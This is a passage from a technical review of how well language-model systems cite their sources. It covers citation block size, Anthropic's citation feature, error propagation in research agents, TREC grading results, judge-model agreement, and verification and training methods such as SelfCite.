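In all 16 combinations of model and amount cited, the best size was larger than the smallest available, and in 12 it was four or eight sentences. Answer accuracy hardly changed. The best size also depended on the task. For Llama-3.3-70B and statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, the best size was four sentences for questions that link separate facts and 16 for summaries of government reports, where the evidence tends to lie in long continuous stretches.

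Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, which counted a block as relevant if any of it was relevant. A block of eight sentences meets that rule more easily than a single sentence does. Wang and colleagues respond that their recall score, which judges all the cited text together, fell at the largest block size in 14 of the 16 combinations. This shows that very large blocks make citations worse, but the improvement from small to medium blocks came largely from precision, where the lenient rule applies.

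The main comparison also left out statements that cited only one sentence, where sentence-level citation is most likely to work. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues used half of the questions to choose the best block size for each task, then applied it to the other half. This raised F1 by 16% to 30% over single sentences, but in this test the larger blocks also gave each citation more text.

A large block may contain the evidence without helping the reader find it. When Wang and colleagues graded 200 statements by hand, they often had to read beyond the cited text if the blocks were only one or two sentences long. With blocks of 16 or more sentences, they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part. This is only their impression, since they didn't time the work. A system can avoid choosing between short and long blocks by citing a paragraph and highlighting its most relevant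 sentence, giving the reader both evidence and context.

### A boundary failure in Chinese

Software can also fail to split text where a developer expects. Soon after Anthropic launched its citation feature in January 2025, Chuang and colleagues tested it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions in English and Chinese. The feature didn't split Chinese text properly, and its citations for the Chinese questions averaged about 800 tokens, too long for a reader to find the relevant sentence quickly.

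Chuang and colleagues worked around the problem by splitting the text at Chinese punctuation marks and supplying each sentence as a separate block. With this change, citations averaged 88.8 tokens across the whole benchmark, including the English text. On DuReader, a set of Chinese questions, the feature reached a citation F1 of 93.2, the highest of any system in the comparison. The model could therefore cite Chinese text accurately once it was given sentence-sized blocks.

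It is unclear whether the fault persists. Anthropic's current documentation describes splitting plain text and PDFs into sentences but doesn't mention Chinese or any other language, and no later test seems to have been published. A developer can test this by submitting a few Chinese sentences and checking where each returned span starts and ends. Supplying the text in ready-made blocks, which the feature still accepts, avoids the problem.

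### Evidence outside the citable text

A model can also take a fact from a title or background note that it can read but not cite, so the returned span lacks that fact. Abbas and colleagues discovered this when the dates they had left in titles distorted their results. Repeating the title and date at the start of each passage's citable text solves the problem but makes the prompt slightly longer.

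Charts and photographs are harder to cite. If a model reads the traffic count off a chart but the system can return only text, the nearest thing it can cite may be a caption such as "Daily traffic by year". That citation is valid and leads to the right part of the document, but the caption does not contain the number. A system can instead cite the whole page, as in *VELD-QA*. The reader can then see the chart, but not which bar or line the model used.

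### Notes that outlast their sources

The problem grows when an AI agent works through dozens of documents, because the full text rarely reaches the model that writes the answer. *Interaction as Intelligence* (2025) describes a typical arrangement, in which a browsing agent chooses pages from their titles, URLs and search snippets, extracts the parts it considers relevant, and passes them to a research agent with the page's title and URL. The research agent can then cite a page after seeing only the parts that the browsing agent extracted.

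Many systems add further steps. In AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia, a search service returns extracts from web pages and a summary of the results. A small model turns these into notes with citations, and a larger one, the orchestrator, writes the report from the notes. The orchestrator also has access to a list of every source's title and address, so it can cite a page from its title alone. Each step shortens or changes the text but leaves the address the same.

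Hirsch and colleagues followed one error through all these steps. The search summary contained a claim that a new US Space Force office would add its tracking data to shared databases, which appeared in none of the retrieved pages. The note repeated the claim and added links to real articles. The report then repeated it more briefly, with the same links. Every link was valid, and the orchestrator had summarized its notes accurately. In another case, a note contained invented commands for a Google cloud service, and the report described them only in general terms, which made the invention harder to recognize.

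To find where errors begin, the researchers compared each sentence with the material its agent had received. If the sentence passed, they checked the agent that had supplied the supporting text. They did this for three systems, using GPT-5 mini as the judge. Its labels matched those of human graders 76% of the time on 50 sentences. The table shows the share of sampled outputs with an error, meaning unsupported content or a missing or incomplete citation.

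| Stage | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft report | – | 61.6% | – |
| Final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one page at a time made far fewer errors than those that combined several. Differences between the models explain part of this. TrajectoryKit used the same small model throughout, and its final reports were by far the worst. But in MS-Agent, the weakest model wrote the one-page summaries, which had the fewest errors of all, so the difficulty of combining sources matters too.

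In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports were traced to the orchestrator, and most of these were missing or incomplete citations. The tracing may undercount earlier errors because it works backward from the report and stops at the first error.

An identifier can also lose its meaning between agents. MS-Agent's notes have their own codes, and its final reports sometimes cited a code instead of the web page behind the note. The code points to a real record within the system, but a reader cannot look it up. Before showing the report, software could replace each code with the web addresses stored in the note.

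When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from the pages cited in its notes, instead of the notes themselves, citation recall over 50 questions rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Simply telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. The gains in recall are uncertain because each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points.

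### Pages cited from a search snippet

An agent may also cite a page that no model in the system has opened. Search results usually include a short snippet from each page, which is enough to write a sentence and cite the page's address. The address is in the search results, so the citation passes a check against the retrieval set. But if the snippet includes the Harrow Bridge's traffic count and omits the note about the tunnel further down the page, the model lacks the information to qualify the figure.

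Singha Roy and colleagues counted how often research agents opened the pages they cited. On one set of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol 28%. Luna worked mostly from snippets with a median length of 585 characters, or about 100 words. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% and Claude Opus 5.5 about 1%. The Claude figures are less informative because Anthropic's search tool encrypts the page content it returns, so the researchers could not see how much of each page the models had already received.

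They also tested whether reading the sources in full would help. They measured smoothing, which means stating a conclusion more strongly or broadly than the cited documents justify. Luna and Sonnet 5 wrote new reports on the same questions, either with web search or with the full text of the documents their original reports had cited. In some runs, the prompt also told them to state the conditions behind each result and to report disagreements between sources. The table gives the share of claims that a GPT-5 judge scored as materially smoothed:

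| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

The full documents alone reduced the smoothing modestly, and combining them with the instructions removed more than half of it. Access to the full text still doesn't guarantee a faithful claim. With every cited document in its prompt and explicit instructions about how to use them, Sonnet 5 overstated about a quarter of its conclusions by the judge's count. A human grader agreed with only 62% of the judge's decisions to flag a claim, so the true rates may be lower.

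## How often a valid citation fails to support its claim

Software can ensure that every citation points to a retrieved passage, but the passage may still not support the sentence that cites it. Estimates of how often this happens range from about one citation in twenty to more than one in three. The studies differ greatly, both in the systems they test and in how they count support.

### Human judgments at TREC 2024

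The one-in-three figure comes from the 2024 round of TREC's retrieval-augmented generation track. Teams could cite only passages from a fixed collection of about 113.5 million, so the results measure whether cited passages support the claims, not whether the sources exist. The organizers made the passages by cutting web documents into overlapping ten-sentence windows, usually 500 to 1,000 characters long. The questions, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships, came from Bing's search logs and needed long answers.

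The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs TREC, trained the graders. They read each answer sentence beside the first passage it cited and recorded full, partial or no support. For 22 questions they worked from scratch, making 6,742 judgments on answers from 45 systems. Thakur and colleagues also had GPT-4o, then a leading model, judge the same pairs of sentence and passage:

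| Support | Human graders | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2,752 (40.8%) | 3,110 (46.1%) |
| Partial | 1,652 (24.5%) | 2,421 (35.9%) |
| None | 2,338 (34.7%) | 1,211 (18.0%) |

TREC scores a sentence without a citation as unsupported, so the 2,338 could include uncited sentences, though probably few. The 45 systems wrote about 8,160 sentences on these questions, roughly 1,400 more than the number of judgments. The gap between the systems' precision and recall scores, which comes only from uncited sentences, implies that about 1,200 sentences had no citation. That is close enough to 1,400 to suggest that the graders judged only sentences with a citation.

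Both graders would have scored an uncited sentence "no support", and they agreed on that score for only about 920 pairs. Uncited sentences therefore account for at most about 920 of the human graders' "no support" judgments, and at least 1,400 of those judgments concern a passage that a system did cite.

The counts also exaggerate failure, because a system could cite up to 20 passages for a sentence and the graders read only the first. A sentence could score "no support" even if a later passage supported it. Nobody graded the later passages, so the size of this effect is unknown.

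When human graders judged the citations, the best system scored 0.793 on weighted precision, which gives half credit for partial support, and several scored below 0.2. The organizers' baseline with GPT-4o scored 0.654, and their baseline with Command R+, the Cohere model in Wallat and colleagues' experiment, scored 0.642. GPT-4o left far more sentences uncited, so its weighted recall was 0.401, compared with 0.583 for Command R+. Both models are now old, so their scores are better evidence of how common the problem was in 2024 than of how common it is now.

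### Who was right when the graders disagreed

GPT-4o and the human graders gave the same score to 56% of the pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds. If each had assigned scores at random, but in the proportions shown above, they would have agreed about a third of the time:

0.408 × 0.461 + 0.245 × 0.359 + 0.347 × 0.180 ≈ 0.34

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it is (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.33.

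The most common disagreement, at 15.1% of all pairs, was over passages that GPT-4o rated as partial support and the human grader rated as no support. In another 5.9%, GPT-4o rated the passage as full support and the human grader rated it as no support.

Thakur and colleagues asked another person to grade, from scratch, 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the original grader disagreed. On the pairs from the 22 questions, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the original grader 31%, and with neither 18%.

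Some of the human graders' errors were oversights. In one case, a system wrote that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and the cited passage gave both ages, but the grader recorded no support. Graders tended to miss facts in the middle or at the end of a passage. They also sometimes recorded full support for a sentence the passage did not support, perhaps because they already knew it was true.

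GPT-4o made different mistakes. It treated police and security specialists as equivalent, and it overlooked claims at the end of a sentence. It also gave partial credit to passages that shared a sentence's theme but contained none of its claims. This last error is serious for measuring misattribution, because a model that has no better passage is likely to cite one that is on the right subject but lacks the right fact.

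The recheck suggests that the human figure of 34.7% is too high, but it doesn't establish GPT-4o's 18.0% as the true rate. Only one person did the rechecking, and nobody rechecked the pairs on which the graders had agreed. Llama-3.1 405B, a large open model, agreed with GPT-4o much more strongly than the independent grader did, but this is weak corroboration because two language models can share a bias. Both sets of graders still found full support in fewer than half of the pairs.

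On 14 other questions, the human graders saw GPT-4o's score before giving their own. Their agreement with GPT-4o rose to 72%, and they recorded no support for 30.7% of pairs. Seeing the score may have led them to notice text they would have missed, or they may have deferred to the score. The different questions could also explain the change, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Human graders and GPT-4o agreed much more closely on the ranking of systems. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, was above 0.79 for both precision and recall. A model can therefore be a useful judge of which system cites better even if its estimate of the failure rate is wrong.

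### Better support, thinner answers

For the 2025 round, the organizers replaced short search queries with several-sentence descriptions of what a user wanted to know. Answers could be up to 400 words long. NIST's graders again judged only one passage per sentence, and Upadhyay and colleagues give support scores for 17 of the descriptions. They also had GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, grade the same systems.

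The best system scored 0.84 with the human graders, but it left out most of what the users asked for. The table compares weighted precision with coverage for six systems. Coverage is the share of a description's subtopics that the answer addressed. People judged it on 22 descriptions.

| System | Support, human graders | Support, GPT-OSS 120B | Subtopics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.95 | 16% |
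| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 40% |
| IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 57% |
| combined | 0.42 | 0.56 | 63% |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.58 | 65% |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 0.50 | 70% |

Kun-Third covered more subtopics than any other system graded this way, but its support score was less than half that of the best-supported system. A broad answer often has to combine several sources in one sentence, and such sentences score lower when only one passage is graded. Narrower coverage does not always come with better support, though, as one system covered only 24% of the subtopics and had a support score of about 0.1.

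A weighted score doesn't show what share of citations failed. A score of 0.36 could mean that 36% of the passages gave full support and the rest none, or that 72% gave partial support and the rest none.

GPT-OSS 120B gave all six systems higher scores than the human graders did, as GPT-4o had overall in 2024. The gap was much wider for some systems. One, whose name indicates that it used GPT-5, scored 0.41 under human grading and 0.68 under the model's. Another's weighted recall rose from 0.48 under human grading to 0.79 under the model's, which moved it from 17th place to 6th. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the model can reliably replace human graders for ranking systems. The overall correlation supports them, but an individual system's rank can still change a lot.

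The rise in the best score from 0.79 in 2024 to 0.84 in 2025 isn't evidence that citations improved. The questions, the length limit and the participants all changed, and a team can top the support ranking by writing very little.

### Current models at TREC 2026

The 2026 round used much newer models. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes seven systems that wrote cited reports of up to 1,024 words, four of them built on GPT-5.6 Sol. The systems' code enforces the rules on citation identifiers and allows at most three citations per sentence, but it leaves the model to judge whether a cited passage implies the sentence.

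Zendel and colleagues report official results for coverage and human preference, but not for citation support. Their two best systems tied for the track's highest score on essential points, 0.892 in one batch of 17 questions. GPT-6.1 Sol produced these scores by checking whether each report fully stated the points on a list. The best systems cited about 25 to 28 sources per report, but the coverage scores don't show how many of those sources supported the sentences that cited them.

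The team's own tests before the competition were less encouraging. GPT-5.6 Terra graded draft reports on six qualities, including synthesis, communication, and references and citations. The proprietary models scored lowest on references and citations, averaging 0.167 out of 2. A system built on GLM-5, an open model, scored 0.667. These grades can't be read as failure rates, because they cover more than whether citations support their claims, and one system's score of zero rested on only nine judgments. Separate checks of citation support also found weaknesses that had not shown up when a model chose the better of two reports.

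Human preference is no better a guide to whether citations support their claims. On the 17 questions, NIST's assessors clearly preferred the GLM-5 reports to those of a GPT-5.6 Sol system, although the Sol reports covered more of the required points and cited an average of 29 sources, compared with 17 for GLM-5. Win rates also depend on the judge model. In a comparison with the organizers' baseline, changing only the judge from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.6 Luna raised the team's win rate from 17.5% to 45.0%.

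### Anthropic's citation feature on long documents

The one-in-twenty figure comes from the test of Anthropic's citation feature that Chuang and colleagues ran in early 2025 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used LongBench-Cite, a benchmark that asks 1,000 questions in English and Chinese about long documents and requires citations to specific sentences. GPT-4o graded the results. The scores below, out of 100, are for the version in which the researchers split the Chinese text into sentences themselves.

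| Question set | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-Chat | Varied requests from real users | 61.2 | 81.7 |
| HotpotQA | Combining facts from several documents | 61.9 | 94.1 |
| MultiFieldQA | Questions about one document | 76.8 | 98.4 |
| GovReport | Summaries of government reports | 79.4 | 99.2 |
| DuReader | Chinese search questions | 88.5 | 99.7 |

Across the five sets, precision averaged 94.6 but recall only 73.6. The average F1, which combines the two, was 81.3. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, defines both measures, and these definitions help explain the gap.

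For precision, GPT-4o scores each citation separately, with full marks if it supports any key point in the statement. For recall, GPT-4o scores all of a statement's citations together, with 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A statement without a citation scores 0, or 1 if it is a transition, a summary or reasoning based on earlier sentences.

A cited span can be relevant without fully supporting the claim. "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1932 and now carries 160,000 vehicles a day [2]" would score 1 for precision, because passage [2] contains the traffic figure, but 0.5 for recall, because the passage lacks the opening date. An answer made up entirely of such statements would still have perfect precision.

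The recall scores also give a range for the share of statements without full support. Let p be the share of statements with partial support and n the share with none. Then:

Recall = 1 − 0.5p − n

On HotpotQA, recall was 0.619, with partial support counted as half. The share of statements lacking full support would be 38% if all the shortfall came from statements with no support, and 76% if it all came from partial support. With recall averaged over the five question sets, the range is 26% to 53%. The true share may be in the upper part of that range, because few citations were irrelevant, so most cited statements that fell short probably had partial support. Uncited statements would move the estimate lower, but the published scores don't show how many there were.

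HotpotQA's low recall fits its design, since its questions need facts from more than one document. A model that cites one relevant sentence and omits another loses recall but not precision.

With ordinary prompting, GPT-4o averaged an F1 of 65.6 on the same benchmark, and Claude 3 Sonnet averaged 67.2. The feature did better, but it was tested with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newer model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the feature. The test included no later Claude model.

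### A judge that was too strict

At TREC, the model judges were more generous than people. On LongBench-Cite, GPT-4o was harsher. Zhang and colleagues had people grade 1,064 statements and 909 citations from three models' answers to LongBench-Chat, using the same rules as GPT-4o. They also ran the trained classifier that Gao and colleagues had used for ALCE, with that benchmark's own definitions. In each cell, recall comes before precision:

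| Model | People | GPT-4o | ALCE classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 61.2 / 67.5 | 47.6 / 53.9 | 46.1 / 29.1 |
| LongCite-8B | 79.6 / 88.9 | 62.0 / 79.7 | 59.6 / 39.5 |
| LongCite-9B | 72.8 / 84.2 | 57.6 / 78.1 | 64.2 / 45.1 |

People gave recall scores 14 to 18 points higher than GPT-4o did. Zhang and colleagues explain that cited sentences often contain words such as "he" or "our method", and GPT-4o didn't count a sentence as evidence when it was unclear what those words referred to. A person who has read the document can work that out from context. Whether GPT-4o was wrong depends on the purpose of the score, since a reader who sees only the returned span also lacks that context.

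Human graders might therefore have given Anthropic's feature a higher recall on LongBench-Chat than 61.2, but nobody graded its answers by hand.

GPT-4o's recall scores matched human scores for 75.0% of statements, and its precision scores matched for 88.8% of citations. The ALCE classifier matched only 47.4% of human precision judgments. Much of that gap comes from ALCE's stricter definition of precision, which often gives no credit for partial support. The classifier also ranked LongCite-9B above LongCite-8B, while human and GPT-4o scores both put LongCite-8B ahead.

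### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

A support score shows that something is wrong with a citation but not how to fix it. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had annotators correct the citations as well as rate them. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3 answered 300 questions, each with ten retrieved passages to cite. Three annotators worked on every answer. They could delete a citation or add one from the other retrieved passages, and had to give a reason for each change. They then rated each statement's citations from 1 to 5.

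The annotators gave the top rating to 62.0% of statements and the lowest to 10.3%. For every 100 citations the models had given, the annotators deleted about 9 as misleading and about 6 as redundant. They added about 14 to supply missing evidence and about 8 from more credible sources. Missing evidence was therefore a more common problem than misleading evidence, much as it was on LongBench-Cite. The model usually had access to the missing passage, since the annotators could add only passages from the retrieval set.

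Xu and colleagues argue that support alone is a poor measure of a citation's quality, because the grader isn't shown what else the model could have cited. In one of their examples, an answer about Newton's law of inertia cites a science-fiction film script. The script supports the statement, so it would receive full marks, although a physics book would be a better source. A strict precision score also gives zero to a passage that only partly supports a statement, even if it is the best one available and citing it helps the reader more than citing nothing.

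They then compared several automatic measures with the human ratings of whole answers, using correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. LongBench-Cite's recall had a correlation of 0.53 with the ratings, and its precision had a correlation of −0.04. The ratings took account of missing, redundant and less credible sources, which precision is not meant to measure. Even so, the result is a reason not to read too much into the precision of 94.6 for Anthropic's feature, because a system can cite only relevant sentences and still leave a reader without the evidence to check the answer.

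### Two graders for the same answers

*Sentence-grounded citations beat prompted citations on ALCE* compared prompted and schema-enforced citations using a more recent model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with five passages per question. The developer counted a claim as supported if any cited passage supported it, which favored the schema because the schema allowed more citations per sentence.

By this measure, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader, 5% to 12% of claims had no supporting citation, depending on the question set and the method. That is far below the TREC figures, but the questions asked for specific facts and the rule for recall was lenient. The precision scores don't give a failure rate for citations either, because they can penalize a passage that supports the claim but repeats what another cited passage shows.

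The developer also had Haiku 4.5 grade the answers, which it had written itself. Combining the published recall and precision into F1 gives the following:

| Question set | Grader | F1 with prompt | F1 with schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Sonnet 4.6 | 88.2 | 91.8 |
| ASQA | Haiku 4.5 | 93.4 | 92.9 |
| QAMPARI | Sonnet 4.6 | 90.2 | 92.9 |
| QAMPARI | Haiku 4.5 | 93.1 | 93.5 |

The post's headline claim is a gain of 4 to 7 points in F1 under both graders, but its own figures show gains of 3.6 and 2.7 points with Sonnet and almost no difference with Haiku. Only the rise in recall appears with both graders. Haiku graded more leniently than Sonnet throughout, especially on the answers written from a prompt. The developer suggests that those answers contained more borderline citations, which only the more lenient grader would accept. That is plausible, but both graders come from the same company,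 and no person checked their decisions.

### Which figures can be compared

Suppose a model answers the question about the Harrow Bridge like this:

The bridge opened in 1932 and now carries 160,000 vehicles a day [2]. A 2015 survey found rust on 40 of its hangers [3].

The same three sentences get very different scores:

| Scoring rules | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
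| TREC | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| LongBench-Cite | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The opening sentence scores 0 under TREC's method because it has no citation and 1 on LongBench-Cite because it doesn't need one. Liu and colleagues exclude it because it contains no claim about the outside world. The sentence about traffic scores 0 under Liu and colleagues' method and 0.5 under TREC's, while LongBench-Cite gives it 0.5 for recall and 1 for precision. An F1 of 81.3 on LongBench-Cite therefore can't be compared with a TREC score of 0.84. FullCite's snippet F1 isn't comparable with either, because it measures overlap with marked evidence instead of support.

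Scores are also hard to compare because the cited sources differ. A TREC passage has about ten sentences, while Anthropic's feature returned spans averaging 89 tokens, or a few sentences. A longer passage is more likely to contain the whole claim, so a system that cites longer passages can score higher while giving the reader more to search through. Audits of research agents usually check live web pages, which may change between the agent's visit and the grader's. Onweller and colleagues' audit is one of these, so its pass rates can't be used to rank research agents against the TREC systems.

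Comparisons are much safer within a single study, where every system answers the same questions and has the same grader. In TREC, the rankings from human and model graders mostly agree, although the failure rates differ. Several kinds of test also point to incomplete evidence being more common than irrelevant evidence. Chuang and colleagues' scores and Xu and colleagues' corrections both fit this pattern, and Hirsch and colleagues likewise found higher precision than recall in the AI-Q research agent.

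None of these results gives the failure rate of a new system on its own users' questions. A developer can estimate that rate by having people grade a random sample of the system's answers, checking each sentence against every passage it cites. If 40 of 400 independently sampled sentences lacked full support, the estimated rate would be 10%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. That margin accounts only for sampling error, not for grading mistakes such as missing a fact at the end of a passage. Having two people grade each sentence and settle their disagreements can reduce those mistakes.

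## Adding a test of support

Grading a sample of answers shows a developer how often citations fail, but it doesn't correct the answers that users receive. To correct those, the developer can have the system check each citation after the model writes it, train the model on a reward for good citations, or take the wording of the claim from the source. The system can also leave a sentence uncited when no passage supports it.

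### Checking the finished answer

citeformer adds an optional entailment check to its grammar. As citeformer's *Verification* explains, the software splits the finished answer into sentences and finds every citation marker. It removes the marker and gives the sentence and the text of the cited source to a classifier, which returns a score for how strongly the source implies the sentence. A score of 0.5 or more counts as support. The documentation suggests 0.7 for academic manuscripts and 0.4 for smaller classifiers, which tend to give lower scores.

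A second test checks for missing citations by comparing every uncited sentence with every source and flagging any that a source implies. If the answer about the Harrow Bridge gave the opening date without a marker, the software would suggest passage [1]. But it would not flag "The bridge is safe for heavy lorries", because no source implies it. A developer who wants to catch unsupported sentences like this has to look for the ones that no source implies.

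Checking whole sentences can also reject correct citations. In "It opened in 1932 [1] and carried about 160,000 vehicles a day in 2010 [2]", each passage supports half of the sentence. Because citeformer compares the full sentence with each passage separately, both citations would probably fail, even though the two passages together support the whole sentence.

Splitting the answer into claims avoids this, because the software can compare the date with [1] and the traffic figure with [2]. It also shows which part of a sentence lacks support. Upadhyay and colleagues describe a TREC example in which a document about the history of sport only partly supports a sentence saying that Jackie Robinson's breaking of racial barriers still resonates and that inequality remains a concern. A checker that scored the sentence's claims separately could keep the supported ones. But splitting is also risky,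 because a document can support every part of a conclusion without supporting the conclusion itself.

When a claim fails the check, the system can drop it, repair it or flag it. Suppose the check rejects "now carries 160,000 vehicles a day [2]". Deleting only the marker leaves a misleading claim without a source, so it is safer to delete the claim as well. To repair the claim, the system could change it to "carried 160,000 vehicles a day in 2010" or search for a newer traffic count, but it would then have to check the new version. The system could also flag the claim and leave the decision to the reader.

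Repair seems to work better for removing bad citations than for finding missing evidence. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) measured the effect of refining citations after the model had written its answer. For Llama 3 8B, citation precision rose from 46.5% to 55.4% and recall stayed at 43%. Across four models already fine-tuned to cite, precision rose by 12 to 15 points and recall changed by at most about one point. Some weaker models did gain recall, such as Llama 2 13B, which rose from 15.4% to 27.1%. These models are all old, but the pattern matters because missing evidence is the more common fault in most of the studies above.

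### Checking the span or the whole document

A check can compare the claim with the exact words cited or with the whole document, and the verdicts can differ. Suppose the three Harrow Bridge passages form one document, and each claim below cites only the sentence about traffic in 2010:

| Claim | Checked against the span | Checked against the document |
|---|---|---|
| In 2010 the bridge carried about 160,000 vehicles a day. | Full support | Full support |
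| It opened in 1932 and carried about 160,000 vehicles a day in 2010. | Partial support | Full support |
| A 2015 survey found rust on 40 of its hangers. | No support | Full support |

The document supports the last claim, but the citation points to a sentence about traffic. Checking the claim against the whole document would miss this error.

citeformer's check uses the whole source. citeformer's *ADR-013* (2026), a design note from April 2026, says that checking only the cited span would produce fewer false passes from unrelated passages in the same document. The library had begun storing the spans that Anthropic's feature returns, but its check did not yet use them. It also cuts each source off at 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, so a correct claim can fail if its evidence comes later in a long document.

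Checking the span alone can also be too lenient. In the longer document described earlier, the sentence after the traffic figure says that the count includes a tunnel beside the bridge. The span supports the claim that the bridge carried 160,000 vehicles a day, but the full document contradicts that claim.

By running both checks, a developer can see what to fix. If a claim passes on the document but fails on the span, it probably needs a different or longer citation. If it passes only on the span, it has probably lost a qualification and needs to be reworded.

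### When the same judge filters and grades

A language model can replace the classifier as the judge of support. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) used one in *Insider Knowledge* to filter sentences in Crucible, a system that writes cited reports. Crucible first generates questions that a good report should address, along with their answers. It then retrieves 20 documents, extracts passages and sentences that match the questions, and assembles the sentences into a report, citing the document each one came from. Before assembly, the filter discards any sentence that the model judges unsupported by its document.

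Dietz and colleagues designed this to test the grading. Their filter used the same prompts as AutoArgue, the automatic grader that later scored the reports, and both ran on Llama-3.3-70B. On 19 report requests from TREC's 2024 evaluation, filtering raised AutoArgue's citation support score by 18% to 20% relative to the unfiltered system. At RAGTIME, a 2025 TREC track for reports based on news in four languages, filtering raised the score from 0.83 to 0.99.

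Part of a gain like this can come from using the same judge twice. Suppose Crucible extracts 100 sentences and the documents support 60 of them. Suppose also that the judge accepts 90% of the supported sentences and wrongly accepts 30% of the others:

Accepted and supported = 0.9 × 60 = 54

Accepted but unsupported = 0.3 × 40 = 12

True support after filtering = 54 / (54 + 12) ≈ 82%

The filter keeps 66 sentences and raises true support from 60% to 82%. But if the same judge then grades the report and repeats its verdicts, it accepts all 66, and the score rises from 66% to 100%. It misses the 12 bad citations because it has already misjudged them. The filter also removes six good sentences, a loss the support score doesn't count.

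AutoArgue gave the filtered approaches at RAGTIME almost identical scores, between 0.97 and 0.99. At a different track, TREC RAG, people graded related systems from the same team, and the weighted precision scores were 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. Dietz and colleagues conclude that their filter exposed a weakness in the automatic grader. The two tracks had different tasks and scoring rules, though, so the gap between 0.99 and 0.80 doesn't measure how far the automatic score was inflated.

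RAGTIME's own human grades allow a closer comparison. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, list automatic and human scores for the same short reports. Nine of the runs with both scores come from Dietz's team and have names that point to Crucible. One has an automatic score of 0.827, which matches the unfiltered system:

| Runs | Automatic support | Human support |
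|---|---|---|
| Apparently unfiltered (one run) | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Apparently filtered (eight runs) | 0.92 to 0.96 | 0.52 to 0.64 |

Filtering probably did improve the citations, and one of the filtered runs had the highest human score of any system in the multilingual task. But human assessors still found full support for fewer than two-thirds of that run's sentences. They required every document cited for a sentence to fully support it on its own, a strict rule that lowers scores for sentences that combine sources.

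People made only 17,071 of the 25,032 judgments used for the human scores because of an error in assigning the work, and GPT-5 Mini made the rest. Lawrie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that citation accuracy is "quickly becoming a solved problem" for systems with reasonable checks, though their automatic scores fit that conclusion much better than their human scores do.

A developer can reduce the circularity by filtering with one model and grading with another, but the two models may share some errors. Grading a sample by hand is still the best check. Dietz and colleagues informally compared two reports themselves, and one of them found the filtered report's citations more faithful. They recommend the filter for ordinary use. This is consistent with their warning about scores, because a filter can help readers even when its own verdicts are useless for measuring its success.

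### Training with SelfCite's reward

Filtering requires extra computation for every answer. A developer can instead train the model to choose better citations, but this requires a reward that distinguishes good citations from bad ones. SelfCite, a method by Chuang and colleagues, computes this reward from the model's own probabilities, without human labels.

Let C be all the sentences in the context, E the sentences that a statement cites, and r the statement. C \ E means the context with the cited sentences removed. The first part of the reward measures how much the statement's probability drops without them:

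Prob-Drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C \ E)

The second part measures how well the probability holds up when only the cited sentences remain:

Prob-Hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

Adding them cancels the term for the full context:

Reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C \ E)

Suppose a model writes that the Harrow Bridge carried about 160,000 vehicles a day in 2010 and cites [2]. The statement's probability is 0.50 with all three passages, 0.01 without [2], and 0.60 with [2] alone. With natural logarithms, Prob-Drop is 3.91 and Prob-Hold is 0.18, so the reward is 4.09. If the model instead cited [3], which is about rust, the reward would be low, because removing [3] would hardly change the probability and keeping only [3] would make the statement very unlikely.

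Chuang and colleagues used this reward in two ways. In the first, the model generates ten possible citations for each statement, and software keeps the one with the highest reward. On average, about five of the ten are different. In the second, they trained the model on 2,000 pairs of answers with the same statements but different citations, using SimPO, a method that makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable. The preferred answer had the citations selected using the reward, and the other had the model's original ones.

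They tested both on LongBench-Cite with LongCite-8B, a model already fine-tuned to cite:

| Method | Citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Choosing among ten citations | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| Training | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| Training, then choosing | 79.1 | 94.7 |

The best version came close to Anthropic's citation feature, which scored 81.3 with a much larger model. Training left the answers about as accurate as before, with an average score of 69.8 compared with 69.6.

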